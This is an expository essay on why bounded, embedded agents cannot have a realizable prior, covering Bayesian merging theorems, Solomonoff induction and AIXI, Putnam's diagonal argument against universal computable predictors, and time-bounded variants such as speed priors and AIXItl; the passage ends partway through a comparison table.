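# Why bounded agents embedded in a larger world cannot have a realizable prior

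## What does it mean for a prior to contain the truth?

In Bayesian inference, a learner assigns a probability to each of several possible explanations of what it observes, and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Probability shifts from explanations that predicted the evidence badly to those that predicted it well. Mathematicians have proved strong theorems about such learners, but most of these theorems require the true explanation to be among the candidates, with a probability above zero, before the first observation. Learning theorists call this condition realizability.

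It is usually easy to accept that a learner studying a coin or a card game has the truth among its candidate hypotheses. This is harder to accept for an agent that is itself a physical object learning about the physical world around it. Its memory and computing time are finite, and its world is much larger than it is. That world also includes the agent itself, possibly copies of it, and other agents who may be predicting it. A number of researchers have concluded that no such agent can have the truth among its candidates. That conclusion depends heavily on what "among" means, which a small example can clarify.

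### Three coins

Suppose a forecaster must state the probability of heads before each flip of a coin, and considers only three possibilities: the coin lands heads a quarter, half or three quarters of the time. Each is a hypothesis, a rule that gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" for the same thing. The three hypotheses together are the forecaster's hypothesis class. The prior is the set of weights the forecaster gives them before the first flip, say 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

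To forecast the first flip, the forecaster averages the three predictions by weight: 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.5. This average is the Bayesian mixture. If the coin lands heads, the forecaster applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to heads, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. The table follows the forecaster through ten flips, eight of which, including the first, land heads.

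| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Weight after one head | Weight after ten flips, eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1/4 of the time | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Heads 1/2 of the time | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.238 |
| Heads 3/4 of the time | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.761 |
| *Forecast for the next flip (heads)* | *0.50* | *0.56* | *0.69* |

If the coin lands heads three quarters of the time, the prior is realizable, and the forecast will keep climbing towards 0.75. But if the true rate is 0.6, the prior is misspecified, because no hypothesis in the class has that value. More data cannot fix this, because Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, and a weight of zero stays zero. In the long run nearly all the weight will go to the nearest candidate, one half, and the forecast will approach 0.5 instead of 0.6.

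### What the condition buys

The good behaviour of a realizable prior comes from one inequality. Write ξ for the mixture, μ for the true environment and w for the weight that the prior gives to μ. Then for every possible sequence of observations x,

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x).

The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms that include w · μ(x), so it cannot be smaller than w · μ(x). Probability theorists then say that the mixture dominates the truth. In the example, the three-quarters hypothesis gives the ten flips a probability of about 0.0063. The mixture gives them 0.0021, which is more than a quarter of that probability (0.0016).

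The inequality limits how often the learner can go wrong. Suppose the truth is a deterministic sequence of zeros and ones with a prior weight of one in a million. Each time the learner bets on the wrong symbol, the mixture had given the right symbol a probability of at most one half, while the true hypothesis had given it one, so the true hypothesis's weight at least doubles. Since that weight cannot exceed one, it can double at most nineteen times, and the learner makes at most nineteen mistakes. For environments that involve chance, Rathmanner and Hutter bound the expected gap between the learner's forecasts and the true probabilities, measured by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard way of comparing two distributions. Summed over all time, this gap is at most ln(1/w), so it must shrink to zero. The bound is 1.4 for a prior weight w of one quarter and 13.8 for one in a million.

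David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic general result in 1962. Their condition, called absolute continuity, is weaker than dominance. It requires only that any event to which the learner gives probability zero also has a true probability of zero. If this condition holds, then with probability one, the learner's probabilities for all future events, including events that concern the entire infinite future, come uniformly close to the true ones.

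QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, gives a proof that tracks a ratio Z, the probability that the true environment gave to the data so far divided by the probability that the mixture gave to them. Under the mixture's probabilities, the expected next value of Z equals its current value. This makes Z a martingale, and a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a limit. When the data come from the true environment, absolute continuity ensures that the limit is finite and above zero. The factor by which Z changes over the next stretch of data is the true conditional probability of that stretch divided by the learner's. Once Z has almost stopped moving, that factor is close to one, so the two probabilities nearly agree. The full proof has to cover all future events at once. It writes the distance between the two forecasts as the expected remaining movement of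 Z divided by twice its current value, and shows that the numerator goes to zero while the denominator does not. In the coin example, Z is the current weight of the true hypothesis divided by its prior weight. It is about 3.05 after the ten flips and can never exceed 4.

A weaker condition would hardly give the same result. *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that if a learner gives every finite run of data positive probability, and its forecasts of the whole future merge with the truth, then absolute continuity must have held from the start.

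A forecaster who spreads belief evenly over every rate between 0 and 1 gives any exact rate, such as 0.65, a probability of zero. If 0.65 is the true rate, the long-run share of heads will certainly be 0.65, yet the forecaster gives that event probability zero however many flips come in. By the strict definition this prior is not realizable, and as QuantEcon points out, its forecasts of the entire future never merge with the truth. Its forecast for the next flip still converges to 0.65, which is enough for most purposes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this convergence weak merging and adds that no single learner can merge in the strong sense with every possible coin.

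### A prior over every program

Since the guarantee covers only what is in the class, the natural response is to make the class enormous. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to include everything that a computer program could generate. Imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it a program whose bits come from flips of a fair coin. The Solomonoff prior gives a string of observations x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

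M(x) = the sum, over all programs p whose output begins with x, of 2^(−length of p).

Short programs carry more weight, because ten coin flips are more likely to produce a given ten-bit program than twenty are to produce a given twenty-bit one. No program has zero weight. Leike uses the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to show that M merges, in the strong sense, with every computable probability measure. By the doubling argument above, a learner that uses M makes at most a thousand mistakes on any sequence that a thousand-bit program generates.

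However, no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that its predictions are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that converge on the right one, but the user can never tell how close the current answer is. A diagonal argument shows that any predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence must be uncomputable.

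AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds action to Solomonoff's prediction. The agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and rewards. At every step, it weights each computable environment by the Solomonoff prior, updated on the history so far. It then works out the expected total reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI earns the highest average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior, but not the highest reward in every environment.

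Every environment AIXI considers is computable or nearly so, but AIXI itself is not. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a Cartesian dualist, an agent that interacts with its environment from outside and whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is computing him. This separation breaks down when the environment contains anything like AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes that an environment containing a second AIXI is outside the class that the first one considers, so even this vast prior does not contain the truth.

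### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) made the video game the standard illustration of the problem. In it, Alexei plays a game through a screen and a controller. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, in full, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI is the mathematical theory of agents like Alexei.

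Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no controller for acting on it from outside, and her choice of action is one more fact about the world she is reasoning about. She is made of the same material as everything else, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself. A large enough world may also contain other copies of her. Because she is smaller than her environment, Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Bayesian learning starts from a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but on their account Emmy does not have room to store even one correct model.

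The Bayesian guarantees hold only if the true environment is in the hypothesis class. A physical agent can include only hypotheses it can store and compute. The true environment contains the agent and much else, so the agent cannot store or compute it. The hypothesis class therefore excludes the true environment, which means the prior is not realizable and the guarantees do not apply.

### Three claims in one

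Put that quickly, the argument runs together three claims that need quite different support:

- Some environment lies outside the agent's hypothesis class.
- The agent's actual world lies outside it.
- The omission does harm.

The literature often moves between them within a paragraph. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, goes from theorems showing that no learner can treat all environments as possible, to the complexity of the real world, to predictions that may never converge. She quotes the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", and that trouble is no surprise when an agent gives probability one to something false. The remark combines a claim about what the world is like with a claim about what follows from being wrong about it, and either could be true without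 the other.

It can be proved mathematically that some environment lies outside the class. For any forecaster, we can build a sequence whose next symbol is always one that the forecaster does not consider more likely. The construction uses no facts about physics, so no facts about physics follow from it. Such a sequence exists even for the forecaster with three coins, but the coin on the table may still be one of the three, the one that lands heads three quarters of the time.

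Showing that a prior leaves out the agent's actual world requires premises about how large that world is, whether a program could generate it, and whether it contains copies of the agent or reacts to the agent's predictions. Some of these premises are hard to establish. Sterkenburg, for example, finds the view that nature is computable difficult to evaluate either way. One also has to settle what it takes for an agent to have a hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be unable to work out most of the consequences. Whether Emmy's prior contains the truth then depends on whether writing down the right laws is enough, or whether she must also be able to calculate what they predict. This question does not arise in the usual Bayesian theory, which assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent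 knows every consequence of what it believes.

Whether a misspecified prior does harm is a separate question, and answering it requires a measure of loss and something to compare the agent with. If the true rate is 0.6, the three-coin forecaster will be off by 0.1 forever. If the true rate is 0.51, its prior is just as misspecified, but the error is only 0.01. The forecaster with the even spread over all rates also gives the truth probability zero, yet its error on the next flip shrinks to zero. Demski and Garrabrant do list dangers for a learner whose class omits the truth. Its probabilities may oscillate forever, its estimates of hidden quantities may be badly off, and it may get the causal structure of its world wrong. They acknowledge that its total log loss, the usual penalty for probabilistic forecasts, exceeds that of each hypothesis in its class by at most a fixed amount. They had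 no comparable guarantee for an agent that has to act on its forecasts, because the optimality results they knew of for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is in the class.

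## Can any computable predictor learn every computable sequence?

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's prior, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. The proof was an objection to Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. Putnam reasoned that if there were one correct degree of confirmation, a computer that predicted by it would be the cleverest possible learning machine, and he proved that no such machine can exist.

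*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reduces Putnam's argument to two demands that no machine can meet together. The machine must be able to learn any pattern a program could generate, which means that once enough of the pattern has appeared, the machine's probability for the correct next symbol must rise above one half and stay there. The machine must also be computable, because otherwise nobody could use it.

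Putnam gave the example of a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted his theory to cover only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam held that scientists' existing methods could establish the prime-number law if it were true, so an adequate account of those methods had to allow for it.

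### A bad sequence for every predictor

The modern proof takes any computable predictor of zeros and ones and builds an infinite sequence one symbol at a time. Before any data arrive, the predictor gives at least one of the two symbols a probability of one half or less, and that symbol becomes the first in the sequence. The proof chooses each later symbol the same way, after running the predictor on the sequence so far. The sequence is computable because a program can produce each symbol by running the predictor and comparing two numbers. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half.

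A program that can only approximate the predictor's probabilities cannot always determine whether one of them is exactly one half. It can still find a symbol whose probability is at most, say, 0.51, which is low enough to keep the predictor from learning the sequence.

For example, after n symbols, k of them ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next symbol is a one. The table shows the bad sequence for this rule, where the next symbol is 0 whenever the two probabilities are equal. The last column gives the log loss in bits, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the symbol that occurred.

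| Symbols so far | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Next symbol | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 01010 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The sequence 0101... is about the simplest pattern after a constant one, yet Laplace's rule loses at least one bit on every symbol. After a hundred symbols it has lost 103 bits, while a forecaster who always assigns probability one half has lost 100. The rule gets the proportion of ones right, but it only counts symbols and ignores their order.

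A predictor of alternation does better on 0101.... It assigns probability 1 to the first symbol being 0 and to each later symbol differing from the one before, so it loses nothing. But it is wrong at every step on 1111..., a sequence on which Laplace's rule loses only 6.7 bits in the first hundred symbols.

A Bayesian mixture can combine Laplace's rule with the alternation hypothesis, giving each a weight of one half. On 0101..., the mixture's total loss is at most one bit. On any other sequence, the alternation hypothesis is eliminated at its first error, and from then on the mixture predicts exactly as Laplace's rule does. So the mixture learns everything that Laplace's rule learns, plus the sequence 0101.... But the mixture is also computable, so the same construction produces a sequence that it predicts badly, 10010101.... *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes Putnam's general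 conclusion that for every learning machine there is another that can learn everything the first can "and more besides", so no computable predictor is the best.

The construction also shows why no program can compute the Solomonoff prior. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) supposes that a program could. The prior's bad sequence would then be computable, so the prior would have to give it some fixed weight w above zero, and the probability of its first t symbols could never fall below w. But each symbol has a probability of at most one half given the symbols before it, so the probability of the first t symbols is at most 2^(−t). If w is one in a million, the two bounds contradict each other at the twentieth symbol.

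### Why no program can list the candidates

There are countably many computer programs, so there are countably many computable hypotheses. We can therefore give each hypothesis a positive weight, with the weights summing to one, and take the mixture. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, this mixture learns every computable environment. Putnam's theorem then implies that the mixture is not computable, but it does not show which step of the calculation a program cannot carry out.

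To include a program in the mixture, one has to know that it defines a probability for every sequence, and so that it finishes its calculation on every input. But no program can list exactly the programs that always finish. Suppose one could. Define a function g as follows: to find g(k), run the kth program on the list on the number k and add one to its answer. A program can compute g, and that program always finishes, so it should be on the list. But its answer differs from the first program's on the input 1, from the second program's on the input 2, and so on, so it cannot be on the list.

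Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* recounts a theorem that Jānis Bārzdiņš proved in 1972 about computable predictors that have to answer on every input. Some such predictor can learn all the sequences in a set if and only if a single program can generate a list of computable sequences that includes them all. Every such list leaves out some computable sequence, so none of these predictors can learn every computable sequence.

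Putnam thought that working scientists escape this difficulty. They propose hypotheses as they go, and at any time they use the earliest proposal that the data have not refuted. If somebody ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, they will adopt it and keep it. But Sterkenburg, drawing on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, points out that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. If the supply includes every computable hypothesis, no program could have produced it. A Bayesian with access to the same supply would learn just as much. The limit therefore applies to every computable method, Bayesian or not.

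### Solomonoff and Levin's way round

Solomonoff proposed a cleverer alternative to the mixture of all computable hypotheses, and Leonid Levin formalized it around 1970. Sterkenburg explains the construction as an attempt to avoid the diagonal argument by enlarging the class of hypotheses until it contains its own best member.

No program can list all and only the programs that always finish, but a program can easily list all programs in order of length. The program for g is on this list, at some position k. On input k, it has to run itself and add one to its own answer. This would be a contradiction if it ever gave an answer, but it runs forever instead. A universal Turing machine can run any program on the list, so the enlarged class contains a member that can imitate all the others.

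Levin carried the idea over to probabilities. A machine that reads random bits and prints symbols as it goes may stop printing at some point. Suppose a machine prints zeros forever if its first random bit is 0, but prints a single 1 and then nothing more if its first bit is 1. If the probability of a string is the probability that the output starts with it, then 0 and 1 each have a probability of one half, but 10 and 11 both have a probability of zero. The probabilities of all two-symbol strings therefore add up to only one half. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities to strings in which the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x, but never to more.

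The class also needs a weaker standard of computability. An algorithm can estimate the Solomonoff prior M(x) of a string x by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length of the program) to a running total whenever a program's output turns out to begin with x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x), but nobody can tell how much it still has to rise, because a program that has run for a long time without printing anything may still print x. A quantity that a program can approach from below in this way is called semi-computable.

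A program can list all the machines that turn random bits into output, and therefore all the semi-computable semimeasures. Their mixture is itself a semi-computable semimeasure, so it belongs to its own class, and it dominates every other member. The Solomonoff prior is such a mixture. Putnam's construction does not work on this mixture because it has to find a symbol with a probability of at most one half. The mixture's probabilities can only be estimated from below, and such an estimate can never confirm that a probability is at most one half, because it might still rise.

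An attractive way to read this result, which Sterkenburg connects with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to treat the members of the class as rival predictors instead of hypotheses about the world. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds a given rival's by at most a constant, the logarithm of one over that rival's weight. This bound holds without assuming that nature is computable. The mixture would do well whenever any method did well, and that may be as much as one can ask of a method.

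### The diagonal argument returns

A predictor has to output the probability of the next symbol given the symbols so far. For the Solomonoff prior M, the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1) divided by M(x). A program can approach both numbers from below, but the ratio of its estimates may move in either direction. If its current estimates are 0.20 for M(x1) and 0.25 for M(x), the ratio is 0.8. If the estimate of M(x) later rises to 0.40 while the estimate of M(x1) stays the same, the ratio drops to 0.5.

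Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach the ratio from below. Suppose one could. The Solomonoff prior learns the sequence 111..., so after enough ones it gives another 1 a probability above one half, and the program would eventually detect this. We could then search for a number of ones at which this happens, write that many ones, and add a 0. The prior would also learn a sequence that continued with ones forever after that 0, so we could repeat these steps indefinitely, and each search would succeed. The result might begin 1110111110110.... It is computable because every search ends. But just before every 0, the prior gives a 1 a probability above one half, so its forecasts never converge to the truth. This contradicts the prior's ability to learn every computable sequence.

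This is essentially Putnam's argument of 1963. Later authors usually simplify his second demand to require that a program can compute every probability the machine gives. Putnam required only that a program can work out how many more confirming instances would push the machine's probability above one half. Any predictor whose forecasts a program could approach from below would meet that weaker demand.

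The forecasts of Solomonoff induction are therefore only limit-computable. Leike and Hutter had already proved this in a different way, and they also examined two ways to repair the leak. The first rescales the probabilities at every step so that those of the two continuations sum to one, and the result is again limit-computable. The second removes the contribution of all programs that stop printing. For at least some universal machines, the result is then not even limit-computable, because computing it would require knowing which programs print forever.

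### Would a more powerful machine help?

Leike and Hutter consider limit-computability the minimum requirement for an ideal model. Sterkenburg asks how a forecaster would use a limit-computable predictor. The forecaster must give a prediction before the next symbol arrives, and so must decide when to stop the approximation. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and, like any other computable predictor, fails to learn some computable sequence. If no program could make it, the forecaster does not have a usable method.

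Even if one accepts limit-computable predictors, none of them is universal among its own kind. Imagine a computer with an oracle for the halting problem, a device that reports whether any given program will ever finish. This computer can calculate the forecasts of any limit-computable predictor. It can therefore carry out Putnam's construction against that predictor, and the sequence it writes down is itself limit-computable. A stronger oracle brings more predictors within reach and more sequences along with them, and Sterkenburg shows that the argument goes through again at every level of the standard hierarchy. (Reflective oracles, which may randomise, are built differently.)

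Sterkenburg finds almost no content in the common reply that Solomonoff induction is an ideal to approximate, for instance by capping the length and running time of the programs. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a set of caps under which that predictor counts as an approximation. Every approximation is also computable, so it cannot learn every computable sequence, which was the property that made the ideal attractive.

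### How complex a predictor has to be

Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short program can learn even just the reasonably simple sequences. He measures the complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A program can generate a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong by running the predictor and reversing each guess. This takes only a few lines more than the predictor itself, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than it is. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more, however much time and data it has.

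Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in zeros forever, even if a billion random bits come first. But a simple predictor cannot learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. An agent whose program is a million bits long may do well in many worlds that take far more than a million bits to describe, but it cannot do well in all of them.

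Legg also shows that the bound is nearly exact, by describing a predictor of complexity only slightly above n that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The predictor contains a number h, which is how many programs of at most n bits print forever. At each step it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed one more symbol than the data so far. It then picks one of these whose output matches the data and predicts that program's next symbol. Programs that stop printing are eventually excluded, which leaves finitely many candidates, and the data are enough to identify the right one. No general procedure can calculate h, so someone would have to supply it.

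There is also a limit to proving that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity. For any consistent formal system that can express such claims, there is a threshold of complexity above which the system cannot prove them, even when they are true. Legg puts this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system.

He attributes the difficulty to sequences that are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence whose first n symbols take fewer than 2^n steps to generate, provided the predictor's running time is unlimited.

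### How much a computable learner can do

Belot asks how common failure is. If any infinite sequence of zeros and ones is allowed, a predictor that guesses the next symbol can learn only countably many of the uncountably many sequences. This comparison does not work for computable sequences, because the ones a predictor learns and the ones it misses are both countably infinite. Belot therefore uses a game in which two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a few symbols. The second player wins if the sequence ends up outside a given set. If a program can win as the second player against any opponent, the set is "effectively meagre", meaning small in the sense of being easy to leave. The set of sequences that a computable predictor learns is always effectively meagre, because the second player can win by adding the symbol that the predictor did not predict on every turn.

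A meagre set can still contain nearly everything that anyone encounters, so this result does not give a probability of failure. For example, a typical continuous function, in the closely related sense that topologists use, has no slope at any point, but most functions in a physics textbook do have slopes.

Belot also shows that a predictor can do much better if it doesn't always have to answer. He describes a machine, due to Karlis Podnieks in 1975, that runs roughly the first log₂ n programs on a fixed list after seeing n symbols. It waits until one of them has reproduced the data and printed a further symbol, then predicts that symbol. If no program does this, the machine never answers. A program that leads to a wrong prediction no longer matches the data, so the machine never uses it again. It can therefore make at most about twenty wrong predictions in the first million symbols, and its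 failure rate goes to zero on every computable sequence. By contrast, no computable predictor that always answers can keep its error rate below one half on every computable sequence.

The machine does not always make a prediction. If the right program is fiftieth on the list, the machine may give no answer until about 2^50 symbols have arrived, and on some sequences it will search forever. This is also why the diagonal construction fails against it. The construction has to wait for each prediction in order to write down the opposite symbol, and it stops because at some point no prediction comes.

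Belot proves that a computable Bayesian can imitate even this machine. The Bayesian starts each forecast at one half and runs the machine. If the machine answers, the forecast moves slightly towards that answer, and the longer the answer took, the smaller the move. A program can therefore calculate the forecast to any desired accuracy without determining whether the machine would ever answer. On every computable sequence, the symbol that the Bayesian considers more likely is correct almost all the time. But the forecasts always stay between 0.49 and 0.51, so the log loss remains close to one bit per symbol, and the result does not contradict Putnam's theorem.

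This prior gives every individual infinite sequence a probability of zero, so by the strict definition it is misspecified for every deterministic sequence, including all those on which its best guesses are nearly always right. Belot finds that a computable prior that gives probability one to the set of computable sequences also has a limitation. It cannot learn some sets of sequences that other computable learners can, even though giving that set probability one seems reasonable for Bayesians who know that their data are computable.

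A Bayesian will not discover these limits by examining the prior. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Mark Schervish proved in 1985 that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) strengthens this result by showing that calibration is topologically rare. Bayesian forecasters are nonetheless certain that they are calibrated, because their own priors assign a total probability of zero to the sequences on which they would fail.

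### Is our world one of the bad sequences?

Putnam's theorem gives no reason to think that a predictor will ever encounter the sequence constructed to defeat it. Unless the world responds to the predictor's forecasts, the data would match that sequence only by coincidence. For example, a coin does not start to alternate between heads and tails because a statistician has adopted Laplace's rule. A predictor fails on many other sequences too, but for those Carnap's answer to Putnam still has some force. Carnap was willing to miss the prime-number law because he did not think that nature contained such laws, and a diagonal argument cannot show that it does.

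The theorem concerns computable sequences, but the world might not be computable. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) argued that any two sequences of forecasts that pass a suitable test of calibration must come to agree. In a comment on the paper, Schervish remarked that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". If he is right, even a prior over every computable hypothesis could leave out the truth.

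The truth lies outside the class of computable hypotheses only if its probabilities are uncomputable. Uncomputable data is not enough, because a fair coin flipped forever will, with probability one, produce a sequence that no program can generate, yet the hypothesis that the coin is fair is easy to compute.

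## What changes when the predictor has limited computing time?

Putnam's theorem allows the predictor any finite amount of computing time before each symbol. A physical predictor has to answer before the next symbol arrives, so it can run only a limited number of steps. Under such a limit, the diagonal argument also shows how much computation is needed to generate the bad sequence.

### A sequence slightly costlier than the predictor

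Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 steps per symbol. A program that generates the predictor's bad sequence has to run the predictor and then pick a symbol. If picking the symbol takes ten steps, the program takes 1,010 steps per symbol. So a program with one per cent more computing time than the predictor gets every symbol right on a sequence that the predictor cannot learn. Anyone with a copy of the predictor and a slightly faster computer could produce this sequence.

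In Putnam's version, the bad sequence is computable, so it belongs to the class that the predictor was supposed to learn. Here the bad sequence takes more computing time than the predictor, so the argument does not rule out a predictor that learns every sequence that takes sufficiently less time than the predictor itself. Vladimir Vovk described something close to this in 1989. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) explains his method, which first sets two limits on the environments to be learned. The limit on running time grows as some power of the number of symbols n, such as n², and the limit on how much of an environment's program the computer may read in that time grows only as the logarithm of n. A single predictor then learns every environment within these limits, and its own running time is also polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster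 than some fixed power of n. But it fails on some environments that exceed the chosen limits, including some that run in polynomial time.

No polynomial-time predictor can learn all polynomial-time sequences. For any such predictor, the diagonal argument constructs a sequence that contradicts every prediction. Computing this sequence takes only slightly longer than computing the predictions, so it also takes polynomial time and belongs to the class. The argument therefore rules out a predictor only if its target class is broad enough to include sequences that take those few extra steps to compute.

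The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, is closely related to this argument. In its modern form, it states that for any reasonable time limit f(n), there is a yes-or-no problem that a machine can solve in about f(n) · log f(n) steps, but that no machine can solve in substantially fewer than f(n). The proof describes a machine that reads another machine's description, runs that machine on that same description until the time limit, and gives the opposite answer. Any machine that finishes within the limit must therefore disagree with the first machine on at least one input. The logarithmic factor accounts for the extra steps needed to simulate the other machine and keep track of time. Unlike most claims that a particular task, such as breaking a cipher, must be slow, the theorem needs no unproved assumption. But the problem it constructs is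 artificial, and the theorem does not identify which naturally occurring problems are hard.

### What a mixture costs

A Bayesian mixture needs a prediction from every hypothesis it contains. Suppose the hypotheses are all programs of up to 20 bits that take at most 1,000 steps per symbol. If no program is the beginning of another, there are at most 2^20 (about a million) of them. Running them all can take about a billion steps per prediction, which is a million times the limit for any one program. Programs of 20 bits are also very short, since three letters of ordinary text take 24 bits, and each extra bit of program length doubles the number of steps the mixture needs.

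The mixture over all measures computable within a given time is much too slow to belong to that class. Solomonoff and Levin avoided the diagonal argument by finding a class that contains its own mixture, but Hutter notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a class limited by computing time has no such member.

The sequence built to make the mixture fail takes slightly more than a billion steps per symbol to compute, and every hypothesis in the class predicts it poorly. After 1,000 symbols the mixture has lost at least 1,000 bits, because it never gave the correct symbol a probability above one half. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of at least 2^(−20), so the mixture's loss can exceed that of any hypothesis by at most 20 bits. Every hypothesis must therefore have lost at least 980 bits, while guessing with a fair coin loses exactly 1,000. A forecaster restricted to this class could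 hardly do better than a coin, although one with enough computing time could predict the sequence perfectly.

Some ways of using a large class take less computing time. Sunehag and Hutter point to a common technique in reinforcement learning, where the learner draws a few hypotheses at random according to their current weights and works only with those. However, the guarantee for the full mixture does not automatically apply to the sample.

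### Time-bounded AIXI

An agent also has to choose actions, which is harder than predicting. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not even limit-computable. They also prove that a version whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best possible is limit-computable. Neither version can run within a fixed time.

AIXI's planning method could use a mixture limited to programs of length l and running time t. Hutter calculates that this would take about 2^l times as long as planning in a single known environment. He considers such a planner useless in practice because it still examines every possible sequence of actions and responses. In chess, it would match any player that searches all continuations by brute force within a given time, but such players play very badly.

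Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, therefore proposed a different agent, now called AIXItl, that searches through programs that choose actions instead of programs that generate environments. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Since a program could get its action chosen by overestimating, AIXItl accepts only programs that come with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under AIXI's prior. Each time it acts, it runs all accepted programs of up to l bits for t computation steps each.

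Each action takes AIXItl about t · 2^l steps. Before the first action, it must also check whether each string up to a chosen length is a valid proof. With a limit of 1,000 bits, that is about 10^301 strings. The program for AIXItl is very short, containing little more than the search procedure and the three limits, so the difficulty is almost entirely the computing time it needs.

Hutter also lists weaknesses that faster hardware would not remove. A program may act well without being able to prove a good estimate of its reward, in which case AIXItl will not select it. AIXItl may also switch programs from one step to the next, which can go badly when one program has to continue another's plan, as when a chess player takes over somebody else's game.

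### Priors that penalise slow programs

A fixed time limit excludes every slower hypothesis completely. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a gentler approach in 2002, the speed prior, which includes slow programs but gives them less weight. Filan and colleagues define a variant that is easier to compare with the Solomonoff prior:

S(x) = the sum, over all programs p that print x, of 2^(−length of p) / (steps that p takes to print x).

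Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps has the same weight as a 10-bit program that takes about a million. The prior assigns a total probability of at most 1/t to the outputs that no program can produce within t steps.

Under this prior, a hypothesis's weight w shrinks as the data grow, because its program has to run for more steps. The dominance inequality therefore fails, but the weight shrinks slowly enough for the prior to learn. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. The prior's total loss on those symbols is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits, which is about 140 bits for a million symbols. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so a forecaster who always guesses the likelier symbol makes at most 140 mistakes in a million, compared with at most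 100 under the Solomonoff prior.

Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for every environment involving chance whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, to within a constant factor. If the loss on each prediction is between 0 and 1, the forecaster's expected extra loss over n symbols, compared with someone who knows the true probabilities, grows no faster than √(n log n), so the extra loss per symbol shrinks to zero. They have no such result for Schmidhuber's original prior and suspect that none holds. That prior in effect counts the length of a program twice, which is a heavy penalty when the data are random and only long programs can reproduce them.

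Both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy, but neither is computable in polynomial time. If one were, its bad sequence, which is constructed to make it wrong at every symbol, would also be computable in polynomial time. But then the prior would have to make only a logarithmic number of mistakes on that sequence, which is a contradiction. The table compares the predictors' running times and what each provably learns.

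| Predictor | What it learns | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Vovk's predictor | Environments within limits fixed in advance | Polynomial |
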